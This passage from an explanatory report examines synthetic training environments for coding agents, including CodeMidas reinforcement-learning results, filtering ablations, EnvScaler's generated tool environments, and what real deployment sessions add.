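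Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO, and its scores rose on all five outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, which tests repairs to real repositories, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a whole program, the share of tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, the number of searches and file reads it made before its first edit also rose, from about 23 to 36.

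To separate quality from quantity, the team repeated the training with smaller sets and with about 8,000 tasks from before the cleaning and filtering.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | 200 held-out CodeMidas tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 8,000, unfiltered | 17.1 | 40.2 |
| 1,000, filtered | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 3,000, filtered | 19.1 | 43.2 |
| 5,545, filtered | 21.7 | 44.7 |

Training on a thousand filtered tasks worked slightly better than training on eight thousand unfiltered ones, and gave about two-thirds of the full set's gain on DeepSWE. But on SWE-bench Pro, the full filtered set beat the unfiltered one by only 0.6 points. The filters also remove tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from, so some of their benefit may come from more suitable difficulty rather than better tests.

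The benefit of going from 3,000 to 5,545 tasks is less certain. The batch size was 32 and the learning curves cover 70 steps. If each batch held 32 tasks, training used at most 2,240, so neither set would have run out and the difference would be due to chance. The full set led at every checkpoint from step 40 on, but checkpoints from one run aren't independent.

### Inventing the tools as well

CodeMidas needs existing programs, but *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates the programs as well as the tasks. A language model reads tasks from public collections, infers what kind of system each would need, such as an order database, and writes that system in Python with its rules and tools. One agent then sends each system 100 test calls while another checks the responses against the source code. The 191 systems that passed average about 19 tools each. The pipeline fills them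 with data and produces about 7,000 tasks, each with functions that check the final state. The reward is the share of checks that pass.

Song and colleagues used 140 of the environments for SFT and 51 for reinforcement learning, and they report that their Qwen3 models improved on three tool-use benchmarks. An environment passed if it handled at least 85% of test calls correctly. One that handled exactly 85% would complete a typical 15-step attempt without an error only about 9% of the time (0.85¹⁵), although the tests included deliberately awkward calls that an ordinary attempt may never make.

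In one version of the tasks, a simulated user reveals the request bit by bit. Invented environments can therefore include conversation, but the user's goal and way of asking for it come from a model.

### What deployment data adds

CodeMidas's results weaken the case for rebuilding users' sessions to get large numbers of coding tasks. Public code is plentiful, solutions can be tested against its original behavior, and nobody has to share private data. The Apple team's invented websites had already matched or beaten its recorded ones on most tests. But nobody has published a comparison between CodeMidas tasks and an equal number rebuilt from users' sessions.

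Logs contain several things that these substitutes lack. CodeMidas removes a feature and asks the model to restore it, so it never produces a question about existing code, the most common specific purpose in *SWE-chat*. Its descriptions are explicit by design, so the model gets no practice interpreting vague requests such as "nightly export is missing orders, pls fix". Neither method can determine how often real users need each skill, information that made the targeted environments in TRACE more useful than general ones.

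GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written examples, then added interaction data from Microsoft's employees. It reports "meaningful improvements" from the change, including higher acceptance rates in several languages, but gives no figures. Using employees' sessions also gets around the problem of customer consent, though a software company's employees are not typical customers.

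Much of this knowledge doesn't require many sessions. If debugging makes up 12% of requests, a random sample of about 1,000 sessions measures that share with a standard error of one percentage point. A developer could get those sessions from volunteers, measure what people ask for, and generate tasks from public code in the same proportions. Finding rare failures takes far more data. A developer needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000, and consumer sessions may never contain a failure that happens only in business software.

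The accountant's spreadsheet is harder for every method. If CodeMidas removed the shop's export function, running the original code would reveal the column order. But unless the agent put that order in the task description, the second pass would probably delete the check for it as incidental. Only a complaint from the accountant would show that the order matters, and at a business customer that complaint would usually be in a session the developer can't use.
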